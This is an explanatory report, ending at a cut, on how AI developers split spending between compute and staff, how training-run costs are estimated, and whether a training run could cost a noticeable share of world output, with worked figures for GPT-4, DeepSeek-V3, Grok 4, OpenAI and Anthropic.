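# Compute and staff costs in AI development, and whether training runs could cost a large share of world output

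## What an AI project pays for, and how a cost is compared with world output

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) spend their money mainly on computing power (compute) and people. The balance between the two has shifted a lot in ten years. Because spending on compute has grown, some forecasters argue that training an AI with human-level abilities would cost a large share of the world's annual output.

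The remaining questions are how and why the split between compute and staff costs has changed, and whether one training run could cost a noticeable share of world output. Both are easy to get wrong because the "training cost" of the same run on the same chips can be $55 million or $600 million, depending on what it includes.

### Training runs and FLOP

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. In a training run, a cluster of computers feeds the model examples (for a language model, text cut into short pieces called tokens), measures how far the model's output is from the right one, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The cluster repeats this for weeks or months. Later stages of training, which reward the model for good answers or finished tasks, use compute in the same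 way.

Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP, not to be confused with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six FLOP per parameter per token, two to produce the prediction and four to work out the corrections to the parameters.

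Suppose a lab trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training takes 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each chip can do at most 10¹⁵ FLOP per second but averages 40% of that, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. The run therefore needs 50 million chip-hours, or 20,000 chips working for 104 days. If the lab rents chips at $2 an hour, the run costs $100 million, and the hardware's price-performance is 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar.

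### Three budgets

The lab pays for more than this one run. It pays for chips or rented cloud time, electricity if it owns the chips, researchers and engineers, and data, some of which it licenses or pays specialists to write. Once it has a product, it also pays for computing to serve customers. Compute's share of the total depends on which costs one includes, and there are three common choices of what to include.

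The narrowest budget covers only the final training run, the computation that produces the released model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, uses this definition, which excludes the experimental "derisking runs" that prepare for the final run.

A wider budget covers all model development in a year. The computing part, called research compute, includes experiments, the generation of artificial training data, failed runs and final runs. In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, based on three language models from 2020 to 2022 and on Meta's AI infrastructure. Later evidence points to the upper part of that range or beyond it. Epoch AI found that final runs made up a minority of spending on research compute at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT,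 and at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. The two figures differ partly in scope, since a company's research compute includes basic research and work on models it never releases, while Cottier and colleagues were estimating the cost of one model at a time.

The broadest budget covers the whole company. It adds sales, legal and administrative staff, offices, marketing and, above all, inference compute, which is the computing used to run finished models, mostly for customers.

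With round numbers, the invented lab's year might look like this:

| | Final training run | All model development | Whole company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | $100m | $400m | $1,200m |
| Staff | $10m | $300m | $500m |
| Data | – | $100m | $100m |
| Other | – | – | $200m |
| **Total** | **$110m** | **$800m** | **$2,000m** |
| Compute's share | 91% | 50% | 60% |
| Staff's share | 9% | 38% | 25% |

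Each column includes the one before it, so the $400 million of research compute includes the $100 million final run, and the company's $1,200 million is that $400 million plus $800 million of inference compute. Widening the budget to include the researchers lowers compute's share from 91% to 50%, and adding the cost of serving customers raises it to 60%. That rise would not occur at a lab with few customers, while at a lab with a very popular product, compute could far exceed all other costs even if research stayed just as labour-intensive.

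This makes it hard to compare shares over time. If someone compares the staff share of a model's development in 2020 with the staff share of a whole company in 2026, part of the difference will come from the arrival of customers. The shares also depend on which items are left out. Cottier and colleagues count neither the purchase of data nor the staff who operate data centres. Leaving data out of the invented lab's development budget would raise compute's share from 50% to 57% with no change in spending.

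### Three prices for the same chips

Suppose the lab buys its 20,000 chips instead of renting them, and each costs $30,000, including a share of the servers and networking. The lab then needs $600 million before it can start. But the chips will still work when the run ends, so charging the full price to one model would overstate how much of their value the run used up.

The amortised cost charges the run only for the part of the chips' useful life that it consumes. Cottier and colleagues estimate this from the speed at which newer chips make older ones less valuable. On their figures a chip loses about 28% of its value in a year, and for a run of a few months the formula comes to roughly:

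amortised cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

The division converts chip-hours to chip-years, and 0.32 is the continuous yearly rate of decline. For the lab's run, this gives about $55 million with new chips, or $40 million if the chips are a year old when the run begins. Electricity adds around $4 million, if each chip with its cooling draws one kilowatt and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Spreading the purchase evenly over five years would instead charge the run $34 million. There is no single true figure, because the result depends on the convention used to divide up a cost that the lab pays once.

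The rental price, $100 million here, has to cover the owner's buildings, staff, idle hours and profit as well as the wear on the chips. Cottier and colleagues found that cost estimates based on public cloud prices were, on average, about twice as high as those from the amortised method. They consider the cloud figure an overestimate for developers that own their hardware or have private agreements. If a developer rents its compute, its cost is whatever it pays the owner. This was the case for OpenAI in 2024, when it owned no significant amount of compute, according to Epoch AI.

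The gap between purchase price and amortised cost is much wider. For GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire, while the amortised hardware cost plus energy came to $40 million. The purchase price shows how much capital a rival would need, and the amortised cost is the better guide to whether the model pays for itself.

The choice also affects how the budget divides between compute and staff. If the lab ran the same experiments with the same staff, but did all $400 million of its research compute on its own chips, amortised on the same terms as the final run, that compute would cost about $236 million. Compute would fall from 50% of the development budget to 37%, and staff would rise from 38% to 47%.

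### Pay in shares

Staff cost is also ambiguous, because it includes stock-based pay (pay in company shares) as well as salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. Cottier and colleagues added 25–40% to base salaries to cover taxes and benefits. Stock-based pay is an expense in the accounts, but the company hands over no cash. Existing shareholders bear the cost, because each ends up owning a smaller part of the company.

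Suppose $200 million of the invented lab's $500 million staff cost is equity. With equity included, staff make up 25% of the lab's spending. Without it, staff make up $300 million of $1,800 million, or 17%, and compute rises from 60% to 67%. Excluding equity changes real estimates by similar amounts. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues studied, staff accounted for 29–49% of development cost with equity and 19–33% without it.

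An estimate of how long a company's cash will last should leave out pay in shares, but a comparison of researcher and chip costs should include it, because a researcher who accepts half their pay in shares would presumably want more salary if the shares disappeared. Epoch AI includes non-cash expenses such as stock-based pay when it breaks down company spending, and the percentages for staff and compute in what follows do the same unless stated otherwise. Shares in a young private company are hard to value because they have no daily price, and Cottier and colleagues warn that their pay estimates may be particularly unreliable for firms like the early OpenAI for this reason.

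### World output

World output is the value of all final goods and services that the world produces in a year. It equals the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP). Only final goods are included, so the flour in a loaf of bread counts once, as part of the loaf.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) put world output in 2026 at **$128 trillion**, in current dollars at market exchange rates, in its October 2026 *World Economic Outlook*, as charted in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026). This report uses that figure for every share of world output from here on, except in calculations taken from other sources.

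Comparing a cost with world output requires a fixed figure for output, because output changes from year to year. The IMF now expects real growth of 3.1% in 2026, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026), but output in dollars grows faster than that because it also reflects inflation and currency movements. The IMF's April edition put it at $86 trillion in 2020, $126 trillion in 2026 and $158 trillion by 2031. A cost that a forecaster in 2020 put at 1% of world output would be about 0.7% of 2026 output.

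The alternative to market exchange rates is purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the fact that a dollar buys more haircuts and rent in Delhi than in New York. This method gives a much larger figure for world output, $223 trillion for 2026 in the April edition. According to the World Bank's explanation on Our World in Data, it is more appropriate for comparing material well-being. Market rates are the better match for AI costs because a chip costs about the same number of dollars wherever the buyer lives, though they fit construction labour less well, since it is cheaper in poorer countries. Market rates also yield the larger share, so using them favours the claim that training could take a large part of world output. A cost of $1 trillion is 0.8% of output at market rates and under 0.5% at purchasing power parity.

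### A yearly flow and a purchase that lasts

GDP is a flow, measured per year, while a cluster of chips is a stock, bought once and used for several years. Dividing the cluster's price by annual GDP gives a percentage that looks ordinary but is easy to misread.

A typical data centre that draws one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If everything in it lasted five years (the buildings last longer), it would cost about $8.5 billion a year, and a 100-day training run that used the whole site would account for $2.3 billion of that. The cost of the run could therefore be reported as 0.03% of world output if it included the full upfront cost of the site, or as 0.002% if it included only the run's share of the yearly cost.

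If a training run needed more chips than exist, factories would have to make them first, and the hardware's purchase price would be the right measure of the strain on world production. Statisticians calculate GDP without deducting depreciation, as FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* notes, so a new data centre counts at its full price in the output of the years when people build it. The strain would also depend on how long the building took. Hardware worth $10 trillion is 7.8% of world output if the world makes it all in one year, and 1.6% a year if it takes five. If the chips already exist and will later be used for other work, their amortised cost is the fairer measure.

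A few amounts, set against $128 trillion:

| Amount | Share of world output | Time the world takes to produce it |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.0008% | 4 minutes |
| $1 trillion | 0.8% | 3 days |
| $10 trillion | 7.8% | 4 weeks |

There is no agreed point at which a share of world output becomes noticeable, but 1%, or $1.28 trillion, is a reasonable threshold. A training run at that price would cost 640 times the invented lab's budget for the year. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, which is 0.008% of a year's world output. The industry's total capital expenditure on AI, the money that companies spend in a year on chips, buildings and other long-lived equipment, is much closer to 1%. Epoch AI describes it as approaching $1 trillion a year. But that sum buys equipment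 that many companies will use for years to run research and serve customers, and no single training run uses more than a small part of it.

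## What it costs to develop one model

Developers rarely publish what a model cost, so outsiders have to estimate the cost from the hardware. Cottier and colleagues did this for models that ranked among the ten largest by training compute at release. They chose them from a database of 796 notable AI models, considering only the 276 that came out between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training compute. The first version of the paper covered 45 models, and the revised version covers 41. They also collected 52 purchase prices and 90 rental prices, covering 24 kinds of chip.

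They used three costing methods:

- **Hardware and energy:** the amortised cost of the chips, servers and networking for the final training run, plus electricity.
- **Cloud rental:** the chip-hours of the final run multiplied by a historical rental price.
- **Full development:** hardware and energy for experiments as well as the final run, plus the pay of the research staff. This needs far more information, so they applied it to only four models.

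The cost of a frontier training run, estimated by the hardware-and-energy method, has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9), doubling about every nine months. Estimates based on rental prices give almost the same rate, a factor of 2.5 a year. Leaving out models that Google trained on its own chips, whose prices are harder to estimate, raises the rate to about 3. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, puts the rate at 3.5.

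### The bill for GPT-4, step by step

OpenAI has not said what hardware it used for GPT-4. According to an analysis that Longport (2023) carried, the company used around 25,000 A100 chips, made by Nvidia, for 90 to 100 days. Training finished in August 2022. These inputs and the factors in the paper are enough to come close to the published estimate by hand:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
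| Chip-hours | 25,000 chips × 95 days × 24 hours | 57 million |
| Price of one chip | A100 in 2020 | $15,000 |
| Add the rest of the server | × 1.66 | $24,900 |
| Add networking between servers | × 1.23 | $30,600 |
| Value when training starts | ÷ e^(0.32 × 1.75 years) | $17,500 |
| Value lost during the run | $17,500 × (57 million ÷ 8,760) × 0.32 | $36 million |
| Electricity | 57 million hours × 0.66 kW × $0.08 | $3 million |
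| **Total** | | **$39 million** |

The 1.75 years run from August 2020, three months after the A100 went on sale, to the start of training in about May 2022. The electricity line is based on a rated power of 0.8 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. On average, chips of this type draw about 75% of their rated power during training, and cooling and power distribution add another 10%.

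This calculation gives $39 million for the run and $765 million for buying the cluster, close to the published figures of $40 million and $800 million. The match confirms only the arithmetic, because the inputs could be wrong. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that about 20,000 chips were used for the same length of run, which would lower the cost of the run to about $32 million. Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for models trained on purchasable chips, so by their method GPT-4's run could have cost from $12 million to $160 million.

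The estimates could be checked against real costs in only two cases. Meta logged 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million, for OPT-175B, its 2022 replication of OpenAI's GPT-3. The rental method gives $1.5 million for that run, and the hardware-and-energy method gives $0.7 million. For BLOOM, an open model from the same year, the final run's share of the project's budget works out to about $1.2 million. The rental method gives $2 million for that run, and the hardware-and-energy method gives about $0.9 million.

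Averaged across models, chips account for 44% of the final training run's cost, the rest of the server for 29%, networking between servers for 17% and energy for 9%. The split between chips and the rest of the server is approximate because it comes from only three price comparisons, and the networking share is based on one reference design.

### Why renting looks more expensive

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* published the rental-price estimates of $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Gemini Ultra, Google's largest model of 2023. The hardware-and-energy method gives $40 million for GPT-4 and $30 million for Gemini Ultra, so the choice of method changes which model is more expensive.

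For GPT-4, the calculation above comes to $0.69 per chip-hour, while $78 million spread over the same hours comes to $1.37. The private quotes that Cottier and colleagues requested were lower than the public prices, so they used the rate for a three-year commitment to try to avoid inflated list prices. Most of the remaining gap probably reflects the owner's other costs, which the rent has to cover.

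Epoch AI's 2026 data-centre cost model includes these costs, among them maintenance and the return that investors expect. In that model, servers cost their owner 24% of their purchase price each year and make up 60% of the site's total annual cost. Applying those proportions to a $24,900 share of a server gives about $10,000 a year, or $1.14 an hour, which puts GPT-4's run at $65 million. This estimate is rough because the proportions describe newer servers than OpenAI used, but it suggests that the cloud company's profit explains only a minor part of the difference.

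The gap is much larger for Gemini Ultra because Google designs its own chips, called TPUs, and does not sell them. Cottier and colleagues estimated that one TPU costs Google about $5,200, the geometric mean of $2,200, based on manufacturing costs, and $12,100, based on the market price of a comparable chip. At their depreciation rate, the hardware had also lost more than half its value by the time Google trained the model. A cloud customer would have paid Google's full margin, so $191 million is a better estimate of what the run would have cost an outsider than of what it cost Google. The $30 million estimate is accurate only to within a factor of five.

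### Adding the researchers

The full-development method covers GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. To estimate staff costs, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the number of contributors named in each model's paper by the share of their working time they spent on the project, their yearly pay and the length of the project. For most models, they assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of full-time hours on the project, with a range of 5% to 80%. Median pay was $330,000 a year, with about $200,000 in salary, taxes and benefits and the rest in equity.

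With compute scaled up from the final run to the whole of development, the hardware for GPT-3 cost $4 million and the hardware for GPT-4 cost $90 million. Across the four models, the total cost divides as follows:

| | Pay in shares included | Pay in shares left out |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 47–64% | 61–76% |
| Research staff | 29–49% | 19–33% |
| Energy | 2–6% | 2–7% |

Server parts other than the chips account for 15–22% of the full development cost, and networking for 9–13%. Both shares are smaller than in the final run alone because the full cost also includes staff. If hardware was 47–64% of GPT-4's development cost too, the $90 million implies a total of $140–190 million.

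Excluding equity removes about 40% of a typical researcher's pay but none of the hardware cost, so staff make up a much smaller share of the total. The size of this drop is very uncertain because the assumed value of equity ranges from $35,000 to $490,000 per person per year, and the assumption about working time is equally uncertain.

Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, 49%, which Cottier and colleagues think is unusually high for a frontier model. Google's chips were cheap, which lowered the hardware cost and so raised the staff share, and the Gemini paper named 941 contributors, compared with 284 for GPT-4. Cottier's team assumed that 428 of the 941 gave only about 1% of their time, and suspect that even this may be too much. The staff share barely changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4, although hardware cost more than twenty times as much for GPT-4. Four models are too few to establish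 a trend, and the team warns against extrapolating from them. In TIME's *The Billion-Dollar Price Tag of Building AI*, Cottier said he expected the staff share to shrink if developers kept increasing compute.

### Experiments, failed runs and unreleased models

The final run is the last step of a search, and its cost leaves out the rest. Cottier and colleagues put total development compute at 2.2 times the final run, as the middle of their range of 1.2 to 4. The evidence was thin:

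- The smaller versions of GPT-3 added 14% to the compute of the largest one, which sets a minimum because it excludes failures and other experiments.
- The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- BLOOM's final run used 37% of the project's energy, which implies a factor of 2.7.
- One estimate for Meta's AI infrastructure gave one unit of experimentation for every two of training, with some retraining counted as training.

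Company accounts give higher factors. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three developers:

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | October 2024 to September 2025 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
| Research compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Final runs as a share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
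| Final runs in dollars | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Research compute ÷ final runs | 10.4 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

Both numbers for OpenAI are estimates. Documents that the company shared with investors in September 2024, and that reporters later saw, put its 2024 spending at $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years". Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years, which doubles the research figure to $2 billion and gives the $5 billion total. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion, and final runs would account for 8% of it. The documents' figures also included projections for the last quarter of the year.

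The $480 million covers final runs for models including GPT-4o and the video model Sora Turbo, but most of it is for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The middle of those ranges gives a cost of roughly $400 million. The run would have cost $130 million if all three inputs were at the low end, and $1.2 billion if all three were at the high end. Even at the high end, final runs would account for only about a quarter of the $5 billion.

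The Chinese companies' research spending is more certain, because both disclosed it when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. For these companies, the uncertain figure is the cost of the final training runs. Denain and Wu estimated it from the FLOP used to train each released model, assuming that the chips ran at 15–35% of their maximum speed in the main stage of training and that each chip-hour cost $1.50 to $3. They matched spending to models released one quarter later, since developers pay for compute months before a release.

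Much of MiniMax's higher share comes from one model, its video generator Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that the model's final run cost $18 million, with a 90% range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2%, close to the other two companies. That figure is a lower bound, because the research spending still includes the work on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers compute bought from other companies and omits any research on its own hardware.

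The shares also measure spending, not FLOP. Experiments probably take a smaller share of the computation than of the spending, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a carefully prepared final run.

Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments, because they can copy what already works by reading papers, studying the leading models and training on those models' outputs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. If followers do need fewer experiments, the first developer to reach a given ability pays for a long search, and later ones can reach it for much less.

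### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

The best-known published training cost covers only a final run. In its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese developer DeepSeek gave the bill for a model that it described as comparable to the leading closed models of the time:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
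| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| **Total** | **2,788,000** | **$5.576 million** |

The reported 2.8 million chip-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applied a general cost formula to the model's size and training data and estimated 2.5 million. Its dollar estimate was only $2.9 million, mostly because it assumed cheaper computation. DeepSeek's rental price of $2 per chip-hour is also an assumption. The company trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At $30,000 per chip, including servers and networking, such a cluster would cost about $61 million to buy.

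DeepSeek said the $5.6 million excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one component of a design to measure its contribution.) It also excludes salaries and the development of two earlier efforts that V3 drew on: DeepSeek-V2, which supplied two central parts of the design, and the R1 series of reasoning models, whose outputs were used in the final tuning. If DeepSeek's final runs took the same share of research compute as those of the three companies above, the research compute behind V3 would have cost $25–58 million.

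Some published figures cover even less of a model's development. A table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists $0.53 million for MiniMax's M1 model, but that sum covers only three weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good answers. MiniMax had already trained the underlying model.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

Public evidence on the cost of leading models has become sparser as costs have grown. As of mid-2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI separately estimated that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. It reached that cost both from rental prices of around $2 an hour and from hardware wear and electricity, so the two methods do not always differ by a factor of two, as they did in earlier years. The number of chip-hours is the least certain part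 of the estimate because it is based on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

Many capable models cost far less. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, cost "a few $10M's to train". Training the larger version of gpt-oss, an openly available model OpenAI released in 2025, took 2.1 million H100-hours according to *Buy versus Build an LLM*, or about $4 million at $2 an hour.

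*DeepSeek V4* (Huang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, from April 2026, uses 49 billion of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. By the rule of six FLOP per parameter per token, the main stage of training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's. At V3's efficiency and price, that would cost roughly $16 million. Reinforcement learning would add to the cost, and newer chips or better software could reduce it.

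### From one run to a whole project

To turn a forecast for one final run into the cost of a project, two adjustments are needed:

project cost ≈ cost of final run × k ÷ (1 − s)

Here k is the ratio of all development compute to the final run's compute, measured in dollars, and s is the staff share of the project's total cost. With k at 2.2 and s between 29% and 49%, the project costs 3.1 to 4.3 times as much as the final run. GPT-4's estimated project cost of $140–190 million is 3.5 to 4.8 times the $40 million cost of its final run. A factor of three to five is therefore reasonable for a single model, including staff.

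The factor is higher for a company's whole research programme. The accounts of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai give values of k between 4 and 10, excluding staff costs. *Report on frontier model training* reached a similar result for GPT-4, starting from leaks that OpenAI spent over $400 million on compute and data in 2022. It put the model's total cost at half a billion dollars, about six times the rental-price estimate of the final run and twelve times the amortised estimate. For a frontier developer, a factor of about **ten** is reasonable, with a plausible range of roughly five to fifteen.

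The higher factor suits forecasts about the first human-level AI, because its developer would have to pay for the search for a working method as well as the successful run. It should apply only once, to the combined cost of the final runs in a period, because the same research supports several models. The factor may also shrink as runs become very large, because small experiments can guide a big run, and a developer that could barely afford the final run would have to limit its spending on everything before it.

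Grok 4's final training runs cost $490 million. If the whole project cost ten times as much, it cost about $5 billion, or 0.004% of world output. At the same ratio, a project that cost 1% of world output would have final runs costing $128 billion, about 260 times as much as Grok 4's.

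## How the split between compute and staff has shifted in AI companies

In 2016 OpenAI spent nearly twice as much on staff as on everything else combined. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent almost six times as much on compute as on staff. Most of the shift had happened by 2022, when OpenAI projected that compute would cost nearly five times as much as staff. Since then the ratio has risen and fallen, and how pay in shares is counted often changes it more than a year of growth does.

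The figures vary in reliability. The best are audited, meaning an outside accounting firm has checked them. Filed figures come from documents a company submitted to a tax authority or financial regulator, which can punish it for misleading statements. Leaked figures come from reporters who saw internal documents, and estimates are outsiders' calculations. OpenAI's 2025 accounts are both audited and leaked.

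### OpenAI, from tax returns to leaked accounts

OpenAI started as a US nonprofit, so it had to publish its tax returns. The New York Times reported in 2018 that OpenAI spent about $11 million in 2016, its first full year, including more than $7 million on pay and benefits for 52 employees. That left less than $4 million for computing, offices and everything else, so it spent at most 0.6 times as much on compute as on staff. In 2017 it spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses. OpenAI had no shares to give employees in those years, so its early staff figures are simpler than later ones.

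OpenAI added a profit-making arm in 2019, and from then on the nonprofit's tax returns no longer covered the whole business. The next useful figures come from a leaked projection for 2022, which Fortune reported in January 2023. OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data, $89 million on staff and $39 million on other things. Computing and data made up 76% of the expected total and staff 16%, so OpenAI expected to spend 4.7 times as much on computing and data as on staff.

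That ratio is probably too high, because the computing figure also includes data and the projection excludes employees' stock options. If OpenAI's staff received the same mix of cash and shares that Cottier and colleagues assumed for researchers, they cost about $147 million, and the ratio drops to 2.8. But ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so little of that year's computing could have gone to serving its users. The 2022 figures are therefore closer to a pure research budget than any OpenAI has reported since.

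Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Compute for serving customers cost about $2 billion more. The Information reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay reached $4.4 billion that year, only slightly less than research compute. Total compute therefore cost about 1.6 times as much as stock-based pay, and the ratio of compute to all staff costs was lower once salaries are included. Some of the stock expense may reflect the rapid rise in OpenAI's valuation, and a year with such a large stock expense is a poor guide to ordinary pay. Still, these figures are hard to reconcile with the common view that staff are a minor cost.

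OpenAI's 2025 accounts are better documented but less informative about the split. The company spent $34 billion, about 0.03% of world output, against revenue of $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. About $19 billion of the spending went to research and development, which includes researchers' pay as well as compute, and close to $6 billion went to sales and marketing.

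OpenAI's payments to Microsoft give a rough idea of its compute bill. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* traces the audited statement, which the Financial Times verified, to the journalist Ed Zitron. It notes that close to half of the $34 billion went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Some of that money was Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue. If Microsoft's share was 20%, as press reports say, about $14 billion remains for computing, or 41% of all spending. OpenAI also bought computing from other suppliers, so the true percentage spent on compute is probably higher.

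| OpenAI | Compute | Staff | Compute ÷ staff | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | under $4m | over $7m | under 0.6 | Filed |
| 2017 | $7.9m | – | – | Filed |
| 2022 | $416m, including data | $89m, without options | 4.7 | Leaked projection |
| 2024 | about $7bn | over $4.4bn | under 1.6 | Leaked and estimated |
| 2025 | about $14bn or more | – | – | Estimated from leaked audited accounts |

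### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's prospectus is the best single source on the split, because it lists compute and staff costs separately over several periods. The company published it on 26 October 2026, ahead of selling shares to the public, and added third-quarter results on 2 November in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). US rules require full-year accounts in a prospectus to be audited, but figures for parts of a year are usually unaudited.

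The company reported compute and infrastructure costs of $433 million for 2023. Its revenue that year was $41 million, according to Parekh in *AI*. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), citing Business Insider, reports that staff costs were more than twice revenue. If this means between two and three times, staff cost between $82 million and $123 million.

Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute in 2025, three times as much as in 2024, according to a draft prospectus seen by Reuters and described in The Next Web's *Anthropic lost $42bn in 2025 as revenue grew 12-fold, Reuters reports* (2026). That implies compute spending of about $2.4 billion in 2024. Total spending, calculated from the operating losses, was $3.4 billion in 2024 and $12.65 billion in 2025. Staff costs in each year could not have been more than the total minus compute.

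More precise staff figures exist for 2026. *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (Ward, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $3.15 billion on personnel in the first half of the year, 486% more than a year earlier, which implies about $0.54 billion in the first half of 2025. Compute cost $2.33 billion in the first half of 2025 and $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). For the third quarter of 2026, Sacra's *Anthropic* puts compute at $9.86 billion, and 杨 puts staff costs at $1.7 billion, including $1.1 billion of stock-based pay.

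| Anthropic | Compute | Staff | Compute ÷ staff | Same, without stock-based pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.43bn | $0.08–0.12bn | 3.5–5.3 | – |
| 2024 | about $2.4bn | at most $0.9bn | at least 2.6 | – |
| First half of 2025 | $2.33bn | $0.54bn | 4.3 | about 8 |
| All of 2025 | $7.33bn | at most $5.3bn | at least 1.4 | – |
| First half of 2026 | $8.95bn | $3.15bn | 2.8 | about 9 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.86bn | $1.7bn | 5.8 | about 16 |
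| First nine months of 2026 | $18.8bn | $4.8bn | 3.9 | about 12 |

When staff costs include pay in shares, the ratio of compute to staff costs has no clear trend. The ratio in the first nine months of 2026 was within the range for 2023. Compute cost more than forty times as much in those nine months as in all of 2023, but staff costs grew almost as fast. Staff costs in those nine months were about a quarter of compute costs.

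Leaving out pay in shares produces a clearer rise, mostly in the third quarter of 2026. The last column needs some arithmetic, because only the third-quarter figure for stock-based pay is stated outright. Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating result, which excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. The difference between the adjusted and ordinary results gives the sum of those two items:

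- **Third quarter of 2026:** the adjusted profit was 15% of $17.0 billion in revenue, or $2.5 billion, and the ordinary result was a loss of $0.6 billion. The difference is $3.1 billion. This matches the $1.1 billion of stock-based pay plus about $2 billion of donations, so the method works where it can be checked.
- **First half of 2025:** the adjusted loss was 159% of $1.16 billion in revenue, or $1.85 billion, and the ordinary loss was $2.1 billion. The difference is about $0.25 billion. If all of it was stock-based pay, other staff costs were $0.29 billion.
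- **First half of 2026:** Anthropic reported that stock-based pay had risen by $1.9 billion from a year earlier, which makes it about $2.15 billion. Other staff costs were then $1.0 billion.

Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, compute costs grew 3.8-fold and staff costs excluding stock-based pay grew at a similar rate, about 3.5-fold. Stock-based pay grew more than eightfold, so the ratio of compute to staff costs including it fell from 4.3 to 2.8. These calculations use rounded figures for losses, so the ratio excluding stock-based pay in the first half of 2025, calculated as 8, could be anywhere from about 7 to 10.

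### The third-quarter jump

Compute costs in the third quarter were more than twice the quarterly average for the first half, while staff costs rose by only 8%. This brought the ratio of compute to staff costs to 5.8, but two unusual items exaggerate the shift towards compute.

The first is the price of computing. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss primarily on computing bought under short-term commitments, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under multi-year deals. Sacra estimates that this short-term computing cost $5 billion, about half of the quarter's compute cost. If Anthropic had bought the same capacity at two-thirds of the price, its compute bill would have been $8.2 billion and the ratio 4.8. (The discount is only an illustration, since Anthropic's long-term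 prices vary by supplier.) The ratio can therefore rise when a company pays more for its chips, even if it doesn't use more of them per researcher.

The ratio also depends on whether the $2 billion of donations counts as staff cost. Anthropic matches employees' charitable gifts, and Nolan describes the charge as non-cash. The company does not count it as a personnel expense, although a donation match is arguably a benefit for employees. Including it would raise third-quarter staff costs to $3.7 billion and lower the ratio to 2.7. The ratio for the first half of 2026 would barely change, because charitable charges in those six months were only about $0.16 billion. It would then be about 2.7 in both periods, with no jump between them.

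Most readers would probably leave the donations out, since the money goes to charities and a company can change such a programme at any time. But the example shows that figures from a single quarter are weak evidence.

Compute's share of Anthropic's total spending has moved differently from the ratio of compute to staff:

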